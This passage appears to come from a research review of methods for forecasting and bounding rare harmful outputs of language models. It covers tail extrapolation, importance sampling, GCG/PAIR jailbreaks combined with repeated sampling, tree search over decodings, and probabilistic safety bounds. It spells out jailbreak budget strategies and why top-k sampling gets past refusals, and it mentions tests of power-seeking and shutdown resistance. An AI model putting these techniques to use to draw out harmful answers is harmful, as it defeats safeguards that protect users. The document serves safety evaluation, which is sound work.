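The third stand-in required sampling 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three when the highest value in the test set was used as the forecast. When the highest $p$ rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This task was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts and sampling can't measure very small probabilities.

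The method also worked for one kind of ordinary use. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better.

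### Choosing which model should write the attacks

A red-teamer with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many prompts or an expensive one write fewer. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. They tested whether a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model was enough to forecast which one would find the riskiest prompt within the budget.

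The forecasts were right about which model was better in 63% of 223 settings. This is a small gain over always choosing the more frequent winner, which would have been right 54% of the time. When the risk of the two models' riskiest prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were riskier and their risk was growing faster, but ten times as many prompts from Haiku was the better choice, as forecast.

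### Ten points and a long line

Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 900 times the size of the test set. They suggest that reaching billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot, but a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test set.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of about 30%. In the worked example, a slope 30% lower or higher would put the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts anywhere between 0.5% and 4%, and for the riskiest of a billion between 19% and 68%. The Gumbel-tail forecasts came without such ranges, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

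Checking that the line fits the points doesn't solve this. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how slowly the tail of a model's toxicity scores thins out, with and without noise added to the input. With 100 tail points, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use, the noise seemed to change the tail's shape considerably, and the fit passed a standard test. With about 1,500 points, the difference was a thirtieth as large.

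Zhou's other results are more favorable to the method. On a log-odds scale, the toxicity scores of all four models tested had tails close to the straight-line type. Two of the tails were slightly thinner, so a straight line would overestimate the risk for those models.

### Whether the test prompts resemble the real ones

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. This was true by design in the misuse experiments, because one model wrote all the prompts for each question from the same instructions. Real users send far more varied prompts.

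Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

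Their analysis splits the forecast error into random noise, bending of the tail, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set. The noise tends to raise forecasts, while the missing kinds of prompt lower them. A better formula can't correct for the missing prompts if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small Qwen model. The technique can't prepare a model for rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the fine-tuning data.

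Past traffic may be a good guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had newer OpenAI models continue them, and counted the failures. For GPT-5.4, the largest error in a predicted failure rate was a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation differed from the live system. Changes in users' prompts since the previous model accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most.

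That result covers only failures common enough to be counted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. They also warn that new features may bring kinds of use that no old conversation contains.

A forecast therefore describes a model together with a source of prompts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) suggests that the scaling law may reflect the spread of prompts in a dataset more than the model's distribution of answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models produce a harmless kind of failure, answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves, and found that the estimates changed substantially when the prompts were generated differently.

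An adversary who learns from each attempt breaks the assumption altogether, and Jones and colleagues limit their claims to adversaries who don't adapt. Even picking the riskiest of several ordinary rewordings makes a large difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, without asking it to make them more effective. They drew 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 100 requests. The original wording got at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the rewording with the highest estimated risk did so for 61%.

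### Measuring harm instead of a stand-in

Angell and colleagues also address the reliance on a fixed sentence or key word by estimating the probability that a judge would call an answer harmful, whatever its wording. They use importance sampling, which makes a rare event common in the samples and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already used it on small models to estimate how often a rare token would be the most probable one. It did better than extrapolating from the models' token scores, and both methods beat plain sampling.

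Angell and colleagues partly suppress the model's internal signal for refusal and draw answers from this less safe version. A harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{P'(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the answers drawn, $P$ and $P'$ are their probabilities under the original and the less safe model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the less safe model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a success.

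With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It generally matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, and a judge's mistakes can distort the estimate. An ordinary refusal is more likely under the original model than under the altered one, so a refusal wrongly marked as harmful counts as more than one success.

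To predict the worst-query risk, Angell and colleagues estimated $p$ for 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% of them to predict the highest values in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this test was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues, because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set and rewordings of the same request appeared in both. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the Gumbel-tail method but did not try this.

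Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend its token scores with the target's, measure how often the model complies at blends where compliance is still common, and extend the trend to the target. They report needing 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. Both techniques make a model produce many harmful answers during testing. Schwarzer and Niekum consider this a danger in itself when the failures are severe, which is their main reason for preferring to extrapolate from prompts that haven't yet failed.

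## Combining prompt optimisation with repeated sampling

An adversary can use computing power to improve a prompt or to sample more answers from it. Most published jailbreaks use nearly all of it to improve the prompt. Beyer and colleagues looked for the best way to divide computing power between the two, in a study first released in July 2025 and published in revised form at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

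They describe an attack by its number of optimisation steps, $T$, and the number of answers it draws from the prompt at each step, $n_t$. The adversary looks for the values that produce the most harmful answer within a computing budget $B$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\mathrm{opt}} + n_t\,C_t^{\mathrm{sample}}\right) \le B$$

Here $C_t^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the cost of improving the prompt at step $t$, and $C_t^{\mathrm{sample}}$ is the average cost of drawing one answer from it.

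GCG normally optimises a prompt for hundreds of steps and then generates one greedy answer from the final version. Generating that answer uses less than 0.01% of the total compute. PAIR draws one answer from each rewritten prompt. Best-of-N jailbreaking does no optimisation and draws one answer from each random variation of the prompt. Beyer and colleagues write that existing attacks don't draw several answers from the same prompt, but their list of earlier methods includes two that draw 50 or 100.

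Judging a prompt by a single greedy answer can miss a large improvement. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and 30% of its other answers are harmful, so that the probability $p$ of a harmful answer on each attempt is 0.3%. If optimisation cuts refusals to 80%, $p$ rises to 6%. Greedy decoding would probably still give a refusal, and the attack would seem to have failed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 samples would have risen from 14% to 95%.

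### What a step costs

Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they used BEAST, which builds an added string token by token, and REINFORCE-GCG, which also uses a judge's scores to guide the search. They attacked four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two hardened Llama models. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

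They ran each attack in its usual form and stored the prompt from every step. They then sampled answers to each stored prompt at temperature 0.7, usually up to 50 and sometimes 500. From these answers they could calculate what different divisions of the budget would have achieved.

| Attack | Cost of one optimisation step, in sampled answers |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
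| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

This comparison uses 256-token answers. A GCG step takes so much compute because it tests hundreds of changes to the added string. The ratios are approximate, since the compute figures in the paper's appendix imply ratios of about 26 for PAIR and 420 for AutoDAN.

At the equivalent of 92 answers per step, a 250-step GCG run uses as much compute as generating 23,000 answers. Drawing 50 answers at the end instead of one adds about 0.2% to the total compute.

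The same ratio determines when another GCG step is worthwhile. While $p$ is small, the chance of success with $N$ answers is roughly $Np$, so raising $p$ or $N$ by the same percentage helps equally. An adversary who plans to draw 100 answers could use the computing for one more step to draw 92 extra answers instead, so the step is better only if it raises $p$ by more than 92%. With 1,000 planned answers, the step needs to raise $p$ by only about 9%. With a single planned answer, it would have to multiply $p$ by 93.

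### What 50 answers add

The table shows the share of requests that succeeded on the two ordinary models with one answer and with 50. On the hardened models, success rates with 50 answers ranged from 3% to 54%.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, 1 answer | Gemma 3 1B, 50 answers | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 answer | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% | 96% | 71% | 96% |
| BEAST | 9% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
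| PAIR | 18% | 44% | 12% | 36% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 84% | 37% | 68% |
| GCG | 25% | 73% | 32% | 65% |

Beyer and colleagues report that adding repeated sampling raises success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computing, or achieves the same success rate with up to 100 times less. The table includes larger gains, up to 48 points for GCG on Gemma 3 1B. The study's first version, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, also had 48 points as its headline figure. It gives separate results for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated sampling raised GCG's success rate by 37 points, or matched its original rate with 137 times less computing. The corresponding figures were 21 points and 8.9 times for AutoDAN, and 16 points and 2.7 times for PAIR. PAIR had less to gain because its usual form already samples an answer at each of its 20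 steps.

The combinations that matched the harm score of the usual greedy test with the least compute drew 100 to 200 answers. For higher target scores, the best number of answers was at or near 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

They also compared three schedules for drawing answers: all from the final prompt, evenly across the steps, or only from the last few steps. The three gave similar results for the same compute. In the tests with random character changes, by contrast, using many different prompts helped a lot. Successive optimised prompts build on one another, so they provide less variety, and the early ones may be weaker. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR from the barrier model because that model requires each version of a prompt to be drawn independently.

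The savings are in arithmetic operations, and an adversary saves as much time only by generating many answers in parallel. The operation count also leaves out judging, which is needed to find the harmful answer among the 200. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used a judge with 8 billion parameters that processed about 2,000 tokens for each answer. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, one verdict takes about eight times as many operations as generating a 256-token answer with Llama 3.1 8B. A GCG step would then take about as many operations as generating and judging ten answers, instead of generating 92 without judging them. A smaller judge would preserve more of the saving.

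### Fewer refusals, but no worse answers

Beyer and colleagues also studied how the judge's scores changed during an attack. The answers fell roughly into three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1. Answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful ones scored above 0.5. The per-attempt probability is therefore a product of two factors:

$$p = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

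Except on one of the hardened models, GCG made the model refuse less often but barely changed how likely its answers were to be harmful when it didn't refuse.

GCG's objective could explain this. It makes the model more likely to begin with a fixed sentence of agreement, but doesn't reward useful answers over useless ones. For one HarmBench request about a scam, the fixed sentence mistakenly named a different kind of scam, and the model responded to the optimised prompt with an answer about that scam instead.

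However, REINFORCE-GCG, which is designed to favour answers that a judge scores as harmful, showed the same pattern. The pattern persisted when Beyer and colleagues used the same judge for the search and the final scoring, and they have no explanation for it.

Some of the same researchers later checked the finding with human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. People's harmfulness ratings did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. This is weak support for the finding, because people rated only flagged answers, which left less room for the ratings to rise.

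To test whether the prompts themselves improved, Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the prompt at each step and compared the success rate with the first prompt's. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates that already worked well on the two ordinary models, so it had little room for improvement there. BEAST's prompts improved only on Llama 3.1 8B.

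Some of the optimisation achieved little compared with sending the plain request. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 answers with PAIR succeeded on 36% of requests, while sending the plain request 50 times succeeded on 46%. The gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that PAIR's rewriting helped.

This may be a weakness of the particular set-up, which used Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight model, to rewrite the prompts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran PAIR on the same target with a newer rewriting model and up to 100 attempts, and PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests. The study also used a different judge and more requests, so the newer rewriting model may account for only part of the difference.

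GCG's prompts worked better than the plain request, succeeding on 65% of requests with 50 sampled answers per request. But sending the plain request 1,000 times also reached 65%, and generating 1,000 answers took only as much computing as 11 GCG steps. On this model, the main advantage of optimising the prompt is that the adversary queries the target fewer times.

Beyer and colleagues also tried an entropy objective, which changes the prompt so that the model spreads its probability over many possible first tokens instead of favouring one agreeable opening. In a separate set of results, they compared it with GCG's usual objective. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective scored lower with one answer (29% against 37%) but slightly higher with 50 (84% against 79%). After only five steps, it scored much higher with 50 answers (64% against 46%). On Gemma 3 1B, the usual objective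 was still ahead after 250 steps.

A researcher who tested only one answer per prompt would therefore have rejected a method that works well with repeated sampling. The result also suggests that an attack can succeed by making the usual refusal less likely, without forcing a particular agreeable opening, as we would expect if alignment is shallow.

### Which model looks safer

With one answer per request, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B under GCG, with an attack success rate of 25% compared with 32%. With 50 answers per request, Gemma looks less safe, at 73% compared with 65%. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful answers. If many requests each have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, sampling once per request reveals few of those requests, while sampling 50 times reveals most of them.

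With only 100 requests, chance could produce a gap of seven or eight points in either direction, so the data are weaker evidence that either model is safer than that repeated attempts affect the two differently. Gemma's success rate rose by 48 points and Llama's by 33, and the 15-point difference is about twice its standard error if the two models' results are independent.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Gemma looks safer under BEAST and less safe under PAIR, with either one answer or 50. REINFORCE-GCG has the same success rate against both models with one answer, but its rate is 16 points higher against Gemma with 50. Under AutoDAN, Gemma looks safer with one answer, but the attack's success rate is 96% against both models with 50.

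A judge's errors can also create a difference between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each produce harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and testers need to measure both kinds of error for each model.

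### Comparing published jailbreaks

Different papers often base their attack success rates on very different numbers of attempts. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from (eight at each of 49 settings), while GCG had one. For a fairer comparison, they suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, by using prompts from its intermediate steps.

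They also tested repeated sampling alone. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unchanged requests 50 times each at temperature 2 and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks, with about as many attempts, had reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for many others. The two evaluations used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

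Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but it shows that a complicated jailbreak may add little to plain repetition on such a list. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any new jailbreak with the same number of attempts at the plain request.

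He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, giving each attack the same number of calls to the target model, up to 100 per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, which searches a tree of possible rewrites, led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%, so more attempts don't always put the simpler Best-of-N ahead.

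Best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests within 100 calls across five target models, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that search for prompts automatically. But Llama Guard 4, an automatic classifier, was the only judge of success, and each run stopped at the first answer it flagged, so false positives may have inflated the figure for Best-of-N.

The result can also depend on whether we measure computation or calls to the target. He and colleagues prefer to count calls because the amount of computation closed models use is unknown, and because companies limit how often users can call their models and may suspend accounts that send harmful requests. An adversary can optimise a prompt on a private copy of an open-weight model without calling the target, but each answer sampled from the target takes a call. Beyer and colleagues' hundredfold saving in computation therefore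 helps an adversary who is short of computing power, but one who fears being blocked may do better to use more computation on optimising the prompt.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation used by GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten templates, with at most ten steps per request. On one version of Tulu 3 8B, reaching a 50% success rate took 521 trillion operations with GCG, 80 trillion with PAIR and 41 trillion with the templates. After ten steps, PAIR had a success rate of 75%, compared with 67% for the templates. The better choice between these two depends on whether the adversary wants to use less computation or succeed more often.

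Model size also complicates comparisons of how much compute an attack needs on different models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing compute by the number of parameters when they compare models.

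These later studies confirm that attack rankings depend on the budget, but neither tested the gain from drawing many answers from an optimised prompt. The evidence for that gain comes mainly from four models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of which reasons before answering. Beyer and colleagues also tried BEAST and PAIR, the two attacks that need the least compute, on Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated sampling again gave much better results than a single greedy answer.

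The experiments used only schedules fixed in advance, which give every request the same number of optimisation steps and sampled answers. An adaptive attack could stop optimising a prompt once it began to produce harmful answers and use the remaining budget on harder requests. The best combination of optimisation and sampling may therefore be more effective than those tested.

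## Searching a model's possible answers for a jailbreak

Random sampling finds a rare answer only by chance. Someone who can read a model's token probabilities can instead search its possible answers systematically, including branches the model would seldom take. In June 2025, Lin and colleagues framed this search as the *jailbreak oracle problem*. (In computer science, an oracle is an imagined device that answers one kind of question.) They presented a revised study, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, at the MLSys conference in 2026.

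### The oracle problem

The tester fixes a model, a prompt $q$, a decoding setting and a judge $J$, then asks whether any answer $r$ satisfies

$$\Pr(r \mid q) \ge \tau(|r|) \quad\text{and}\quad J(q,r)=1.$$

The second condition means that the judge calls the answer harmful. The first sets a minimum probability, which depends on the answer's length in tokens, $|r|$, because every long answer is improbable. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the threshold is

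$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon\, L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled answer, and the tester chooses $\varepsilon$. Lin and colleagues usually set it to one in 10,000.

Greedy decoding produces only one answer to check, while sampling can produce any answer in a tree that branches at every token. Even at a length of only 20 tokens, with ten choices per token, checking every answer would take about three million years at a million answers per second.

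If a search finds a harmful answer, it shows that the model can produce one, at least by the chosen judge's standard. Anyone with the model can check this by reading the answer and recomputing its probability in one pass. A search that finds no harmful answer has either explored every branch it was allowed to or run out of time. If it ran out of time, the branches it didn't reach could still contain one.

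### What the search found

The search program, Boa, first samples a few answers normally, since this is enough for some requests. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible answers, including the less likely branches, starting with the partial answers that a judge rates most promising.

The first version of the study used 90 prompts and five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The revised version used 128 requests in their plain wording and eight models, with ten minutes per request. It also included a control that sampled answers until it had processed as many tokens as the search.

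| Model | First version, search | Revised version, search | Revised version, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 90.0% | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 31.1% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.7% | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | – | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 13.3% | 10.9% |
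| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell by more than half between versions, so it evidently depends a good deal on the list of prompts and the details of the search. The ranking also reflects differences in settings as well as between models, because each model ran at its own defaults. For example, the default temperature was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.6 for Llama 3.1.

Searching found harmful answers to 16 more requests than sampling did on Llama 3.1 8B, and to nine more on Qwen 3. On each of the other six models, the gain was only three to five requests out of 128. Beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step, did about as well as sampling.

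Many of the failed searches were inconclusive because they ran out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, 69.5% of all searches ran out of time and only about 6% exhausted the tree. On the 70-billion-parameter version, 41.4% ran out of time and about 45% exhausted the tree, which was much smaller. At its default decoding setting, the larger model had an average of 1.77 possible tokens per step and refused in about 12 tokens, while the 8B model averaged 2.33 and refused in about 23. Multiplying out these averages gives roughly 950 possible refusals for the larger model and 280 million for the smaller one. An exhausted search therefore partly reflects how few answers the decoding setting allows.

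Lin and colleagues also searched the answers to prompts that other jailbreaks had optimised. For TAP prompts on Qwen 3, the greedy answer was harmful in 13.3% of cases, and the search found a harmful answer in 46.9%. For GCG prompts on Llama 3.1, the greedy answer was harmful in 25.0% of cases, and the search found a harmful answer in 39.1%. With the plain requests, the search had found a harmful answer in 21.1% of cases on Qwen 3 and 24.2% on Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 rate is close to the 25.0% for greedy answers to GCG prompts.

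### Why top-k exposes more than top-p

On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests at every top-k setting tested (5, 10 and 20), compared with 24.2% at the default top-p of 0.9.

After refusal training, a single refusal token often has nearly all the probability. Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 then excludes every other token, while a top-k of 5 always keeps four alternatives, any of which may lead to compliance. The difference compounds with each token, so over the first 20 tokens, five choices per step allow about 95 trillion openings, while the average of 2.33 choices under top-p allows about 22 million.

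Lin and colleagues suggest using both settings in a safety test. Top-p shows how strongly training has concentrated the probability on refusals, and top-k shows what else the model can still produce. The 90% is the share of requests for which the model can produce at least one harmful answer, so a user who samples with top-k might still get a refusal almost every time. The threshold $L_n$ also depends on the decoding setting. The two searches therefore did not have to meet the same minimum probability, which makes the comparison between top-p and top-k less direct.

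According to an appendix to the first version, a jailbreak found under a strict setting remains valid under a looser one. Part of this is certain, because every token allowed by a top-k of 5 is also allowed by a top-k of 10, and every token allowed by a top-p of 0.8 is also allowed by a top-p of 0.9. An answer possible under the stricter setting is therefore possible under the looser one, and just as harmful.

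The appendix also concludes that the answer will still meet the probability threshold, which doesn't follow. Loosening the setting lets in more tokens, which lowers the probability of those already allowed. The appendix's own inequality shows that the answer's probability can only stay the same or fall. If the stricter setting keeps 90% of the probability that the looser one keeps at each step, a 100-token answer becomes about 38,000 times less likely under the looser setting. The threshold falls too, but not necessarily by as much.

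For 30 of the 128 requests, the search on Llama 3.1 8B found no harmful answer at the default settings but found one after the settings were changed. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has overfitted to the default settings. A simpler explanation is that looser settings allow more answers, which would give the same result whatever settings the training had used. In other cases, the search may have run out of time. If a search succeeds at a top-p of 0.8 and fails at 0.9 with the same temperature, the harmful answer must still be possible at 0.9, and the search either didn't reach it or ruled it out as too improbable.

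### What "one in 10,000" refers to

Lin and colleagues' usual threshold compares the probability of one exact answer with that of a typical answer of the same length. They write that it corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations, which would be a worrying rate for a popular chatbot, but the threshold doesn't measure how often jailbreaks appear.

Suppose each token in a typical 100-token answer has a probability of 80%. The whole answer then has a probability of about two in ten billion. The threshold is a ten-thousandth of that, so a harmful answer that just meets it would come up, word for word, about once in 50 trillion draws.

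The answer found has a one in 50 trillion chance of appearing, but the chance that a user sees any harmful answer could be far higher, because many other answers may say the same thing in different words. If there were a trillion of them, each as likely as the one found, the total would be 2%. The search stops at its first success, so it doesn't show whether there are others or how likely they are.

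Lin and colleagues estimated $L_n$ by sampling answers to harmless requests, so the "typical answer" came from a different kind of prompt. A model can answer a harmless request in many ways, which makes each exact answer improbable, whereas refusals of harmful requests often repeat a stock phrase. A harmful answer can therefore meet the threshold and still be extremely rare compared with refusals of the same request.

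On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests for which the search found harmful answers rose from 12.5% with $\varepsilon = 1$ to 24.2% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 31.3% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the strictest of these levels, the harmful answer was at least as probable as a typical harmless answer of the same length.

### What an exhausted search rules out

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* suggests that a company could use Boa to prove that no jailbreak above a certain probability exists for a set of prompts. But its limitations section describes Boa as a way to find failures, not as a formal proof of safety. The latter description is right, because the tree Boa searches leaves out some branches, even when the search exhausts it.

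The first version of the search built a list of refusal phrases and discarded any branch that contained one. But models sometimes refuse and then comply. In one example from the revised study, a model declines to write a thread denying climate change and then writes one. The revised search therefore keeps branches that contain refusal phrases but gives them low priority, so it reaches them only if it has enough time. To save time, it also considers at most the 512 most likely tokens at each step. This limit should rarely matter at ordinary top-p settings.

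The threshold can also make the search miss answers that would pass if completed, because the published algorithm drops a partial answer when its probability falls below the threshold for its current length. Suppose again that typical tokens have a probability of 80%, and that a harmful answer opens with five tokens whose combined probability is one in 100,000, followed by 100 tokens at 90% each. The threshold after five tokens is about one in 30,000, so the search drops the answer, even though the complete answer's probability is about 40,000 times its own threshold. Shallow alignment makes this pattern likely, because harmful openings are improbable but the model continues them confidently.

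Even a search with none of these gaps would not measure how often the model gives harmful answers. It would show that no single harmful answer has a probability above the threshold, but a huge number of answers below it could add up to a large total. In the earlier example, ten trillion different harmful answers, each with half the threshold probability, would together make up 10% of the model's output.

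### Adding up the branches

Two later methods use the same kind of tree to bound the total probability of harm, $p$. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) keep searching after the first harmful answer and add up the probabilities of all the harmful branches they find. Branches never overlap, so the sum can't exceed $p$, assuming the judge is correct. A poor search only makes this lower bound looser.

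The method also assumes that a harmful partial answer stays harmful however it continues. This holds for the simplest judges in the experiments, which check whether an answer contains one of a few listed words. It may fail for judges that evaluate the whole answer, since a later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. Word-list judges also count an answer as harmful if it mentions a listed word only in passing.

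In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.4, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was $3.6 \times 10^{-34}$. If that were the true probability, a computer drawing a trillion answers a second would take about 90 trillion years, on average, to produce one. The result shows that a harmful answer is possible when only the ten most likely tokens are allowed at each step, but it gives no reason to expect one in practice. At a temperature of 1, the bound was about one in 40 trillion.

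Nazeri and colleagues compared this with plain sampling, giving both methods a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. That was enough for only about a dozen sampled answers. None were harmful, so the 95% confidence interval for $p$ ran from zero to about 26%. With Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers were shorter, the upper limit was about 5% at a temperature of 1, and the tree search gave a lower bound of about four in ten million, so the true value could lie anywhere between them.

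Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability from both sides. Their method also records how much probability it hasn't yet examined, including any it has pruned. If $H$ is the total probability of the answers confirmed as harmful and $U$ is everything unresolved, then

$$H \le p \le H + U.$$

In a small worked example, eight runs of the model were enough to establish that safe answers held at least 58% of the probability and harmful answers at least 9%. The remaining 33% was unresolved, so the chance of a harmful answer was between 9% and 42%. The method always expands the most probable unfinished answer next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every partial answer above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

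The tests used five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks, which covered leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. The prompts included instructions meant to weaken the model's safety training. The method labelled a prompt "risky" if it could show that the chance of a bad answer was above 10%, "safe" if it could show that the chance was 10% or lower, and "open" if it could show neither.

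On toxic text, it labelled 281 of the 300 prompts risky for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 52 for a verifier based on sampling. Across the five models, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts while running the model 4.4 times less often. On insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many.

The sampling verifier was an unusually weak baseline because it added up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn and ignored how often harmful answers appeared. A standard statistical test would have needed far fewer draws. For Gemma, toxic answers made up at least 68% of the probability on average. Three toxic answers in a row would be strong evidence of a rate above 10%, since a 10% rate would produce them only once in 1,000 times. The tree search gives certainty rather than the high confidence of a statistical test, but the factor of 7.6 is largely due to requiring the sampler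 to reach certainty too.

The upper bound is the more important advance for safety claims, but it is still too loose for rare failures. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the method would have to confirm that more than 99.99% of the probability is safe. In the experiments, it pruned up to 1% of the probability at every step and counted that as unresolved. Answers were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and longer ones would leave more unresolved. The bounds also hold only at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. Using their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on the same budget, Wadhwa and colleagues labelled fewer prompts risky and none safe, since a lower bound on harm cannot show that a prompt is safe.

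### Search or sampling as evidence of safety

Plain sampling that finds no harmful answer is usually better evidence that a model is safe than a search that finds none. If 10,000 independent draws contain no harmful answer, the probability of one per attempt is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. That limit covers every possible wording, including answers that a search would have pruned. A search that ran out of time gives no such limit, however many branches it examined.

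Large samples also uncover many rare failures without any search. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many requests got at least one harmful answer as when the model gave a single greedy answer to each. The samples also showed roughly how often each request got a harmful answer, which a single answer found by search does not show.

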